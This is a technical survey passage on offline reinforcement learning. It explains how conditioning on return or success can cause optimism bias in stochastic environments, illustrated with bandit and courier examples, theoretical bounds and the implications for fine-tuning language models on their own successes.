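Optimism in a model is sometimes deliberate. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy and a model of the environment towards one shared objective. In a stochastic environment, the best model for that objective is optimistic, giving each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. The method is for online reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps collecting new data, and the optimism is meant to help it explore.

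The method avoids the usual harm by changing the reward. In place of the reward r, the policy receives, apart from constants and discounting,

log r + log( p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) )

where p is the true dynamics and q is the optimistic model. The second term is a fine for every transition that the model makes more likely than it is. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the total of these modified rewards never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so a policy that does well in the model must do well in reality.

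In the five-state example, we add 11 to each return because the method needs positive returns. Action a1 then leads to 21 or 1, for a true average of 11, and a2 leads to 17 or 15, for a true average of 16. The optimistic model gives the good outcome of a1 a probability of 21/22. A planner that used this model with the ordinary returns would value a1 at 20.1 and a2 at 16.1, and would choose a1. With the modified reward, it would value a1 at log 11 and a2 at log 16, which are the logs of the true averages. The penalty has removed all of the optimism, so the planner would choose a2.

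Levine's exact calculation also penalises the agent for its luck, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference. The difference comes from taking the logarithm of the reward. Without it, the sum works out to the logarithm of the average *exponential* of the return, which gives the luckiest outcome too much weight. Taking the logarithm first cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary average. Eysenbach and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one, VMBPO, that lacks this step. VMBPO's objective lies above the expected return and favours policies with variable returns. In their experiments, leaving out the logarithm led to worse policies.

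This idea would be hard to apply offline. The true dynamics p are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to tell real transitions from generated ones and estimates the penalty from its output. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. An offline learner also cannot collect new data, so it would gain nothing from exploring.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Sequence models are also prone to a similar-looking error, but this one is an error in what the model predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include the expert's knowledge of where the prize was.

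In these records, a prize follows every choice. The model predicts the expert perfectly and gives each box equal probability, since each held the prize half the time. When the model acts, it picks a box at random but treats this choice as if the expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as *interventions*, which carry no information about their hidden causes. In the notation of causal inference, the model should predict from P(outcome | do(action)), which is 1/2 here, rather than P(outcome | action), which is 1. Computing P(outcome | do(action)) requires causal knowledge that the records alone don't supply. Yu reaches a similar conclusion with a family of environments in which any learner that only watches demonstrations must sometimes choose badly, although a single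 informative experiment would be enough to avoid this.

The courier can suffer from either error. In the original example, the logbook shows the bridge's true odds, so averaging over the outcomes removes the optimism. Now suppose the drivers used to phone the bridge keeper, took the bridge only when it was down, and never recorded the calls. Every recorded crossing returned 7. Averaging, maximising and taking the worst case all give 7 for the bridge, so a courier who doesn't phone will take it and earn 5.8 on average. Changing the planner can't fix this, but recording the calls would if the courier could phone too.

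The two errors overlap when a hidden cause affects the return. Ortega and colleagues observe that setting a goal is an action, so a model that conditions on the goal draws false conclusions about the hidden cause. If the bridge's position is fixed each morning and the courier cannot see it, a model given a target of 7 acts as if the bridge were down, because it wrongly treats the target, rather than an earlier action, as evidence of the bridge's position.

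### Planners and robots that generate the future

Much recent work on generating actions and futures together uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in many small steps. A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory this way. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) describes two ways of steering it towards reward. The planner can take the desired return as an extra input, or a second network can estimate the return of the unfinished trajectory and steer each step towards a higher one. If the trajectory contains future states, both methods steer the states as well as the actions, and neither treats the states as beyond the agent's control.

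Two early planners allow a rough test of the joint-modelling claim. Diffuser generates states and actions together. The Decision Diffuser generates only the states, given a target return, and a separate *inverse dynamics* model then infers the action that leads from each state to the next. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) recounts the original comparison, in which the separate model had an advantage in deterministic environments but lost it as the environment became more random. If joint modelling caused the problems with randomness, this advantage should have grown instead. However, the comparison measured overall performance and did not isolate optimistic mistakes.

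The five-state example suggests why this kind of separation doesn't help. Given a target of 10, the state planner generates a plan that ends in the state worth 10. The inverse model correctly infers that a1 leads there, so the agent takes a1, but a coin toss determines whether it reaches that state. The plan already depends on a lucky toss before the inverse model is used. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that inverse dynamics assumes a nearly unique action between two states, which often fails in stochastic environments.

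An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, improve the step from plan to action. They treat the inverse model as a product of two factors: how likely an action is to produce the planned next state, and how often the behaviour policy took that action. They replace the second factor with a policy that favours valuable actions, which improves the planner they build on across the D4RL tasks. This doesn't change the planned state, so a plan could still rely on luck. The D4RL tasks would hardly show this problem because they are mostly deterministic.

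In robotics, the joint approach is called *world action models*, which couple the prediction of future video with the choice of actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) lists joint generation, in which one model learns a single distribution over future images and actions, as one of several designs. Systems that only imitate demonstrations have no target return, so by Yu's result they ideally reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

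*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such designs under matched conditions. Letting the action part of the model read the generated future raised success by 15–16% on a benchmark with altered scenes, but lowered it by 2–4% on familiar ones. Adding noise to the content of the generated future changed the actions by less than 1%, while reversing its order in time did far more damage. So the generated future does influence the action, but the study did not swap an unlucky future for a lucky one and did not address optimism.

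*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because it compares decision rules while keeping the data and the underlying video model the same. It measures regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When 5% of the training clips departed from the usual action, the decision rule of world action models had a regret of 0.79. A rule that predicts the result of each candidate action and favours the better ones, with a penalty for straying from the data, had a regret of 0.26. With 25% of such clips, the figures were 0.46 and 0.13. This fits the view that the decision rule matters more than the model. However, the experiments varied how well the data covered the useful actions, not how much the outcomes depended on chance.

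Separate models of the environment can also be too optimistic. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "optimism bias" for a different fault, in which a model receives an action that should fail, such as a grip that is too weak, and generates a video in which the robot succeeds. Joint modelling cannot be the cause, because the 12 model configurations tested take the action or an instruction as an input. Yang and colleagues attribute the fault to training data that consist mostly of successes. Further training on successful recordings raised the task completion rate of one model, DreamDojo-2B, from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score for predicting failures correctly from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100.

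Filtering the data in this way is a form of conditioning before training. If an action works half the time and someone deletes the failures, any model, joint or separate, will learn that the action always works. The *MiraBench* tests also involve actions unlike anything in the training data, so poor extrapolation may be part of the cause. In tests on three two-handed robot tasks, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models showed completed tasks where the robot's grasp had failed. Further training on counterfactual examples cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

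## When does conditioning on return give a good policy?

Conditioning on a return can't skew deterministic dynamics, so it should give a good policy in a deterministic environment and come close where chance plays a small part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines, but their guarantee also depends on how often the target return occurs in the data.

### How far the return can fall short of the target

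The theorem concerns episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the return lies between 0 and H. It supposes unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly, and it adds three assumptions:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned exactly the target return. This is *return coverage*.
2. Every action in every state has one usual outcome, and the probability of any other reward or next state is at most ε. This is *near-determinism*. The starting state may still be random.
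3. After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call such a target consistent.

Under these assumptions,

average target − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The left-hand side is the shortfall, the number of points by which the policy misses what the user asked for. If ε is zero, there is no shortfall.

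One factor of H comes from the length of an episode. Each of its H steps has a probability of at most ε of a surprise, so at most a fraction εH of episodes contain one. The other factor comes from the size of the return, since a surprise can reduce it by at most H points, the whole return.

The factor 1/α comes from conditioning, because the policy imitates only the episodes that hit the target. If surprises occur in at most a fraction εH of all episodes, and a fraction α of all episodes hit the target, then up to εH/α of the imitated episodes may contain a surprise. For example, with ten-step episodes and ε = 0.001, at most 1% of episodes contain a surprise. If 10% of episodes hit the target, at most a tenth of those contain a surprise, but if only 1% hit it, all of them may.

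| Share of episodes with the target return (α) | Bound on the shortfall (H = 10, ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.4 |
| 1/10 | 1.2 |
| 1/100 | 10.2 |

A user who sets the target at the highest return among 1,000 episodes may be relying on a single episode. With α at 1/1,000, the bound is about 100, which is uninformative because no return in this example can exceed 10.

A policy can fall only slightly short of the requested return and still be poor, if the requested return was low. To get a policy close to the best one, the user must ask for the return that the best policy would earn if nothing surprising happened. The gap in return between the two policies is then at most ε(1/α + 3)H². In a fully deterministic environment, the gap is zero if the data contain the best achievable return from every starting state and the user knows what that return is.

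### Three bandits

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three small examples to show that the bound is tight up to constant factors. Each is a *bandit*, a problem with a single decision, so H is 1. The numbers below are for ε = 0.05.

The first bandit has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. With a target return of 1, the agent gets an average return of 0.05. This is far below the target, but the agent could not have done better because it had no other action.

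The other two examples appeared earlier with different numbers. In the second, one action always returns 0.95, and the other returns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Both actions are equally common in the data. Conditioning on a return of 1 selects the risky action, whose expected return is only 0.05, while conditioning on 0.95 selects the safe one.

In the third case, the good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and the bad one with probability 0.05, but the behaviour policy chose the good action only 5% of the time. As before, conditioning on a target return of 1 gives a policy that chooses each action half the time, for an expected return of 0.5. A target of 0 gives a worse policy.

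| Bandit | Target | α | Bound on shortfall | Actual shortfall | Average return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sure payment or long shot | 1 | 0.025 | 2.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Sure payment or long shot | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rarely chosen good action | 1 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rarely chosen good action | 0 | 0.905 | 0.16 | none | 0.05 | 0.95 |

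The second bandit also shows that near-determinism alone doesn't ensure a small loss. With a target of 1, the policy loses 1 − 2ε points compared with the guaranteed reward, which is 0.90 points when ε is 0.05 and 0.998 points when ε is 0.001. The loss therefore grows as the environment becomes more deterministic. The bound doesn't shrink either, because the target becomes rarer in proportion to ε, which keeps the ratio ε/α at 2.

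These are worst cases, and return conditioning can do well even in highly random environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a shop with 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock. Demand is random and switches between four levels. The learners trained on 500 episodes from a sensible pricing policy, and the target return was close to the best policy's expected return. The Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible average, and RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network, earned 97.0%. But behaviour cloning earned 96.8%, so most of this performance came from the quality of the data.

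When the logged prices were uniformly random 90% of the time, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%, while behaviour cloning stayed at 95% or above. The survey attributes this drop to weaker support for the high target in such data. This explanation agrees with the role of α in the theorem, although the simulation did not measure how much of the loss came from luck.

### Failing to combine good parts of different episodes

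Return conditioning can also fail when nothing is random. This failure has a different cause and remedy from optimism bias, though the two may look alike because in both cases the user asks for a high return and gets a low one.

One such failure concerns *stitching*, which means joining the good part of one episode to the good part of another. Suppose that drivers from a northern depot headed for a roundabout half the time and always took the wrong exit there, for a return of 0. Drivers from a southern depot reached the same roundabout and always took the correct exit, for a return of 1. The logbook contains enough information for a northern driver to get a return of 1 by going to the roundabout and taking the correct exit.

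A return-conditioned model can't use this information in the normal way. No episode from the northern depot returned 1, so the model has no data for that target. With a target of 0, it goes to the roundabout half the time and then takes the wrong exit, because that is what drivers with 0 points still to come did. This example follows one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who point out that an unusual schedule of targets would help. If the user asks for 0 at the depot and 1 at the roundabout, a model that uses only the current state succeeds half the time. The Decision Transformer's input also includes the history, so it would still have nothing to imitate, because no driver from the north took the right exit.

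Their experiments with a simulated point moving around a plane are consistent with this. On an easy stitching task, RvS did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. RvS succeeded mainly because the most common behaviour at the start happened to lead towards the useful episodes. When the experimenters added episodes that headed the other way, RvS failed too, and so did one of the value-based methods.

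In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn the unusual schedule into a method. At every step, they condition on the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting the reward received from the previous target. For the northern driver, this gives the targets 0 and 1. The driver still reaches the roundabout only half the time, because the target at the depot does not favor going there. An extended version looks several steps ahead to set the target. Liu and colleagues prove that with enough steps it can find the best policy the data support.

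This is an improvement in deterministic environments but risky where chance matters, because the highest recorded return may be a lucky one. In the five-state example, the method would set a target of 10 and choose the bet that averages 0. In the ten-step game, given enough data, its target would require a win at every remaining step, however many bets the agent had already lost. For larger problems, Liu and colleagues estimate the highest return-to-go with regressions weighted towards the higher returns in the data. That may reduce the effect, but it still favours lucky episodes over typical ones. A method that improves stitching can therefore increase optimism bias.

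### Needing exponentially many episodes

Even without randomness or a need for stitching, return conditioning may require an impractical amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an environment that amounts to a choice between two jobs, which the behaviour policy chose equally often. The right action pays 1 point per step in the good job and half a point in the poor one, and one wrong action stops all further earnings in either job. The behaviour policy took the right action only 10% of the time in the good job, compared with 50% in the poor one.

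Earning k points takes k right actions in the good job and 2k in the poor one, so the chances are roughly 0.1^k and 0.25^k. For 5 points, that is about 1 in 100,000 in the good job and 1 in 1,000 in the poor one, so a model with a target of 5 almost always chooses the poor job. The same holds for every whole-number target below H/2.

A target return above H/2 would work, because only the good job can pay that much. But if episodes last 20 steps (H = 20), fewer than one in ten billion reaches that target. The number of episodes needed grows like 10^(H/2), even though every action has a fixed result.

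*Dynamic programming*, the basis of most value-based methods, avoids this problem by learning from single steps. It computes the value of an action as its reward plus the average value of the states that may follow, so it can combine steps from different episodes. In this environment, about one episode in 20 includes the right action in the good job, so a log of 60 episodes has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. From that example, the method can learn that the action earns 1 point and can be repeated.

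Rare targets also magnify the effect of training error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a second bound for networks that fit the data imperfectly, in which the training-error term is again proportional to 1/α. That term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

One experiment tested the idea with a reward of +1 per step in a small central region and −1 per step in a larger ring around it. The data came from a random walk, and any walk that reached the centre probably spent longer in the ring. Almost no episode had a positive return, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the centre, the same methods did well.

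On D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze, value-based methods did far better than return conditioning. Missing returns and a failure to stitch can explain the gap, but optimism bias can't, because none of the tasks tested had random dynamics. The Decision Transformer did best on a task with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand handling a pen, but the value-based methods recovered on a version with 5,000 episodes.

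### What dynamic programming does without

To compare the two approaches, Brandfonbrener and colleagues set their own bounds beside an existing one for a cautious form of dynamic programming.

| Requirement | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic dynamics | Yes | No |
| Knowing the best target in advance | Yes | No |
| Episodes that earned the target return | Yes | No |
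| Data on the states that a good policy visits | Yes | Yes |
| A network that can represent the solution | The policy for each return | The values, including after every update |

Dynamic programming averages over the outcomes of each action, so it doesn't need them to be predictable. It also computes the best achievable return, so the user doesn't have to specify one. But its network must be able to represent the result of each intermediate update as well as the final values. This requirement is harder to satisfy and to check than that of return conditioning, whose network only has to fit the actions in the data, an ordinary supervised learning problem. Dynamic programming methods are also often unstable in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore recommend return conditioning for nearly deterministic tasks with good data, but not as a general solution.

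Both approaches need relevant data. The survey cites a proof that, for some problems, any offline method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the episode's length, unless the data cover every reachable state.

### Repeating the process on new data

An agent that can act in the environment can run Schmidhuber's method in full, labelling each new episode with the return it actually earned before training again. The Online Decision Transformer, a later version of the Decision Transformer, does the same.

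Repeated conditioning on return can correct a behaviour policy that rarely chooses the good action. In the third bandit above, suppose the agent always conditions on a return of 1. Each round multiplies the odds of the good action by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so its probability rises from 5% to 50%, then 95%, then 99.7%.

But such an agent often learns to follow a range of targets, and then repetition may not reach the best policy. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved that this happens in a wide class of stochastic environments in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022). They also give an example with two actions in which the policy gets worse even when it starts optimal.

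Suppose the target return in the third bandit is 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half. The ideal policy takes the good action when the target is 1 and the bad action when it is 0. In 1,000 episodes, this policy gets a return of 1 about 500 times, 475 from the good action and 25 from episodes with a target of 0 in which the bad action happened to return 1. Training uses all 500 as examples of how to get a return of 1, so the next policy takes the bad action 5% of the time when the target is 1. Its chance of reaching that target drops from 95% to 90.5% and stays there in further rounds. An agent that starts by taking the good action 5% of the time, whatever the target, ends up with the same policy. When the target is 1, its probability of taking the good action rises from 5% to 50%, 86% and 94%, then levels off at 95%.

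Training only on episodes whose return matched their target removes this error. This filter drops the 25 accidental successes, so the ideal policy stays ideal. In their 2025 follow-up, Štrupl and colleagues show that the filtered method becomes *reward-weighted regression*, an older algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by its expected reward and provably converges to an optimal policy. However, the filter discards much of the data, which slows learning.

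In these results, the reward is 1 if the agent hits its target return and 0 otherwise, so the optimal policy is the one most likely to hit the target. When the only returns are 0 and 1 and the target is 1, this policy also has the highest average return. In the five-state example with a target of 10, the optimal policy in this sense always takes a1, and its average return is 0. Repetition with the filter converges to this policy and stays there.

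Some implementations choose new targets from the highest returns collected so far. Štrupl and colleagues describe a related danger, which is that this can lower the average return if high returns are hard to reach, moderate ones are easy, and a failed attempt at a high return ends badly.

Their main results cover the unfiltered method with unlimited data and finitely many states and actions. If the environment is deterministic and the initial policy tries every action, one round finds actions that hit any reachable target. If the environment is almost deterministic, the chance of hitting the target stays close to the best possible after any finite number of rounds. They prove the same for the limit of infinitely many rounds if the starting situations include every relevant combination of state and target, or if each such combination has only one best action. Neither condition is needed if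 every update mixes in some random choice, roughly as the Online Decision Transformer does.

The method can be unstable in environments that are further from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues found stochastic environments where a tiny change in the transition probabilities causes a large jump in performance. In these environments, some transition probabilities are exactly zero. If every transition has a nonzero probability, performance after a finite number of rounds changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it may not be close to optimal.

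The guarantee for almost deterministic environments is consistent with the second bandit, where the loss was largest when ε was small. When the target is exactly 1, the long shot is the best way to reach it, because the sure reward is always 0.95. The agent follows its instruction as well as possible and still earns nearly a full point less on average than it would from the sure reward. A proof that a method hits its targets therefore doesn't show that a high target is a good choice.

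## Can imitating successful episodes do worse than the data?

Exactly imitating successful episodes can lower the average return, but it can't lower the success rate, as measured by the criterion used to select those episodes. A policy that exactly reproduces the action frequencies of successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy, even in a stochastic environment. Russo proved this for episodes that end in either success or failure. In the five-state example with a target of 10, conditioning raises the frequency of a return of 10 from one episode in four to one in two, but lowers the average return from 2.5 to 0.

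### Why the success rate cannot fall

Write Q(s, a) for the probability of eventual success after action a in state s if the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. Write V(s) for the average of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions. Replacing the target return with success in the earlier formula for return conditioning gives the policy that imitates successes:

π(a | s) = b(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

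Suppose the agent follows this policy for one step and then returns to the old one. Its chance of success is the average of Q(s, a) under the new probabilities, which works out to

V(s) + (variance of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions) / V(s)

A variance is never negative, so the step cannot make the policy worse. This holds even when outcomes depend on luck, because Q(s, a) already averages over everything that might happen after the action. Following the new policy in later steps too cannot make things worse, since the same argument applies in every later state.

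The proof assumes that the probabilities are exact and that the state includes everything the behaviour policy based its choices on. It therefore doesn't cover the courier example, because the earlier couriers based their choices on phone calls to the bridge keeper that they didn't record in the logbook.

### A cautious update

The size of the improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo shows that three quantities are exactly equal in every state:

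- *Relative advantage* is the gain from one step of the new policy, divided by V(s).
- *Policy change* is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies, χ²(π ‖ b) = sum over a of (π(a | s) − b(a | s))² / b(a | s).
- *Action-influence*, I(s), is the variance of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions, divided by V(s)².

In one of Russo's examples, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Imitating the successes produces a new policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. All three quantities equal 0.0001. Always choosing the better action would give a success rate of 0.505, so the new policy closes only 1% of the gap. With enough data, it would be easy to tell which action is better, but the update hardly uses this information.

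The new policy also solves an optimisation problem of a familiar type. Estimates of Q(s, a) describe what happens if the old policy makes the later choices, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. *Trust-region* methods therefore maximise the estimated improvement within a limited distance of the old policy. Let d(s) be the average number of visits to state s per episode, and d⁺(s) the average number per successful episode. The policy that imitates successes is then the exact solution of

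maximise the sum over s of d(s) × (average of Q(s, a) − V(s) under π)

subject to: sum over s of d⁺(s) × χ²(π ‖ b) ≤ sum over s of d⁺(s) × I(s)

In TRPO, a well-known trust-region method, the user sets the limit, but here the data determine it, and it is tight when the actions have similar success rates. Limiting the chi-squared divergence also tightly restricts how much the probability of a rare action can increase. With a limit of 1, an action that the behaviour policy takes once in 10,000 times can reach a probability of about 1%. The same limit on the KL divergence KL(π ‖ b), with natural logarithms, would allow about 16%.

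Because of the equality, a developer can estimate the improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the two policies' action probabilities in states from successful episodes. But the usefulness of this estimate depends on how success is defined. In the five-state example with a target of 10, the policy change is 1, which correctly predicts that the frequency of tens will double but does not show that the average return will fall.

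Although the update is cautious, Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating it makes the policy's value converge to that of the best policy among those using only actions the initial policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. In the example with 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by about 1.02, so reaching a probability of 99% takes 230 rounds. For longer episodes, their bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of the required accuracy, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. They point out that standard dynamic programming converges much faster, though the slow updates avoid abrupt changes in behaviour.

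### When success stands in for the return

Most tasks in offline reinforcement learning have returns rather than successes and failures. Russo describes a faithful way to convert returns into successes and failures by rescaling all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labeling each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. Any policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so an update that raises one also raises the other.

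In the five-state example, returns run from −10 to 10, so the rescaled return is (R + 10) / 20. A return of 10 becomes 1, −10 becomes 0, 6 becomes 0.8 and 4 becomes 0.7. Action a1 then succeeds with probability 0.5 and a2 with probability 0.75. If the behaviour policy chose each half the time, the overall success rate is 0.625, and

π(a2) = 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6

The average return rises from 2.5 to 0.6 × 5 = 3, still below the 5 points that a2 earns on average. The return of 10 no longer dominates because the equally common −10 offsets it. Repeating the update would raise the probability of a2 above 99% after 12 rounds.

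The range used to rescale returns affects how quickly the policy improves. With a range of −50 to 50, the two success probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.55, and the average return would rise only to 2.62. Choosing a range much wider than the observed returns therefore makes each update even smaller.

In practice, people often use a simpler rule and call an episode a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo calls such a rule a *proxy*, because it can differ from the objective. Keeping the top 10% of episodes is a rule of this kind, and the Decision Transformer's target return has a similar effect. The threshold determines whether the five-state policy gets better or worse:

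| Criterion for success | Success rate of a1 | Success rate of a2 | New probability of a2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label from the rescaled return | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Return above 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Return above 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Return above 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 3 works better than the faithful labels because it separates the actions more sharply. A threshold of 6 separates them even more sharply, but ranks them in the wrong order. It also permanently eliminates a2, because it reduces the probability of a2 to exactly zero and the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

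Russo's Proposition 7.1 combines the two effects. Write Q̃ and Ĩ for the success probability and action-influence under the proxy, and measure both gains by the true objective over a single step. In every state,

gain with proxy labels / gain with faithful labels = √(Ĩ(s) / I(s)) × correlation of Q̃(s, a) and Q(s, a)

The square root measures how much more sharply the proxy separates the actions, and the correlation, taken over the behaviour policy's actions, measures whether the proxy ranks them as the true objective does. For the threshold of 6, the action-influence is 1 under the proxy and 0.04 under the faithful labels, so the square root is 5. The correlation is −1. The faithful labels gained half a point, so the proxy loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points.

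In a larger example, Russo considers 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1, chosen equally often. One action's rewards average 0.9 and are rarely far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly close to 0 or 1. Moderate to high thresholds improve the average reward substantially more than the faithful labels do, but extreme thresholds favour the volatile actions and make the policy worse than the data.

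The volatile actions have beta distributions whose two shape parameters are equal and vary from action to action between 0.3 and 0.7. If they were all 0.5, the results would be:

| Criterion for success | Success rate of the reliable action | Success rate of each volatile action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the behaviour policy) | | | 0.504 |
| Random label from the reward | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.507 |
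| Reward above 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.501 |

The changes are small because the reliable action starts with a probability of only 1%. The effect switches from benefit to harm at a threshold of about 0.97, well above the reliable action's average of 0.9. A user could not find this threshold from the list of returns alone, because it depends on how each action's rewards vary.

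### Data collected for several goals

Even a faithful definition of success doesn't settle which policy the learned one should improve on. Suppose some drivers in the logbook were told to reach the harbour and others to reach the airport. A method can label every trip with the place it reached and train one policy that takes the destination as an input. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to averaging the behaviour of all the drivers who passed through a state, whatever their instructions, and then reweighting the averaged actions by how often they led to the requested destination.

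The reweighting is Russo's update, and it improves on the averaged behaviour. But the averaging can make the policy worse than that of the drivers who had the right instructions. In one example by Eysenbach and colleagues, a single round lowers the average reward by 13%. More data or a larger network would not prevent this.

A simplified version of another of their examples shows how far the decline can go. Goal A requires action 1. Goal B can follow from either action, with probability 0.3 after action 1 and 0.4 after action 2. Half of the episodes ask for each goal, and the agent starts with the best policy for both, so it always takes action 2 for goal B. After averaging, the two actions are equally common. Reweighting for goal B gives

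π(action 2 | goal B) = 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.57

The success rate for goal B falls from 0.4 to 0.36. If the agent keeps collecting new data and repeating the procedure, the rate falls to 0.33, then 0.32, and approaches 0.3, because the episodes for goal A keep adding examples of action 1. The same averaging explains why the policy in the earlier bandit got worse when it trained on accidental successes from episodes with a different target.

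The problem does not arise if the agent pursues only one goal while collecting data. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose training a second network to predict the averaged behaviour. They divide the goal-conditioned probabilities by this network's output, then multiply by the probabilities of the policy that originally pursued the goal. With this correction, the agent in the example keeps choosing action 2 for goal B.

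On an existing benchmark of goal-reaching tasks, their correction improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement rose to 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the original tasks may happen to be easy because the data are close to uniform. Their proof also requires discarding episodes that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or less likely to produce, but the experiments worked without this step.

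### States that successful episodes leave out

The guarantee against a lower success rate assumes exact probabilities, but a trained network only approximates them. The approximation may be worst in states that are missing from the training data because the successful episodes avoided them by luck.

Suppose all the drivers take the bridge and success means an on-time delivery. They are on time on 90% of days when the bridge is down and 10% of days when it is up. The bridge is up on 20% of all days, but on only 2.7% of days with an on-time delivery. A network trained on the successes therefore has few examples of what to do at a raised bridge, although the bridge will be up on about one in five of the days the network is used.

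Russo bounds the resulting loss. Let Δ be the network's excess cross-entropy per successful episode, compared with the exact policy. Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the exact policy visits a state to how often successful episodes do. (The proof uses the ratio this way up, although the definition in the paper's main text inverts it.) The two success rates then differ by at most

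√(M × Δ / 2)

For the bridge, M is 0.2 / 0.027, or about 7.4. With an excess of 0.02, the success rate could be off by up to 27 percentage points, compared with 10 points if M were 1.

M is always 1 when transitions are deterministic, as in plain text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. A model that continues a text by itself never reaches an unlucky state missing from its successful answers, except through its own imperfect imitation.

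### Language models that learn from their own successes

Developers often fine-tune language models on successes by sampling many answers, keeping those that pass a check, and training the model to reproduce them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that this procedure maximises a lower bound on the probability of passing the check. For a maths problem with a known answer, passing the check is what the developer wants, and no environment adds randomness to the outcome.

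*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that assuming deterministic transitions is sufficient for text completion but fails once user messages and tool outputs enter the sequence. Developers usually train agents that use tools or talk to people only on the tokens the agents wrote. *ECHO* (2026) describes this practice for agents that work in a computer terminal, where the terminal's output goes into the model's context but not into the training loss. As with the Decision Transformer, leaving the output out of the loss doesn't remove the influence of luck, because the output still helps to decide which attempts pass the check.

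The implications for language agents are largely inferred from the theory. If the check measures the real goal, such as whether the customer's problem was solved, exact fine-tuning on successes cannot lower the success rate, however unreliable the tools are. Random faults that ruin the same share of successes after every action don't affect the update, because they reduce Q(s, a) and V(s) in the same proportion. The agent may still handle faults badly, because its successful training examples contain fewer of them than it will meet in use.

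Optimism is a risk when developers rank attempts by a score that depends partly on luck, such as a trading agent's profit, and train on the best. Sampling more attempts then raises the score an attempt effectively needs to be selected. In the five-state example, training on the better of two attempts leaves the average return at 2.5, while training on the best of four lowers it to about 1.6 and the best of eight to 0.5. For a deterministic task with an accurate score, taking the best of more attempts would only help.

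Weighting episodes by their return avoids the threshold only if bad episodes count too. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes a common version that drops episodes with negative returns to keep training stable. In the five-state example, this gives action a1 a weight of 10 from its wins and nothing from its losses. Action a2 gets 6 + 4, also 10, so the policy doesn't change. Adding 10 to every return before weighting would give the faithful update and raise the average return to 3.

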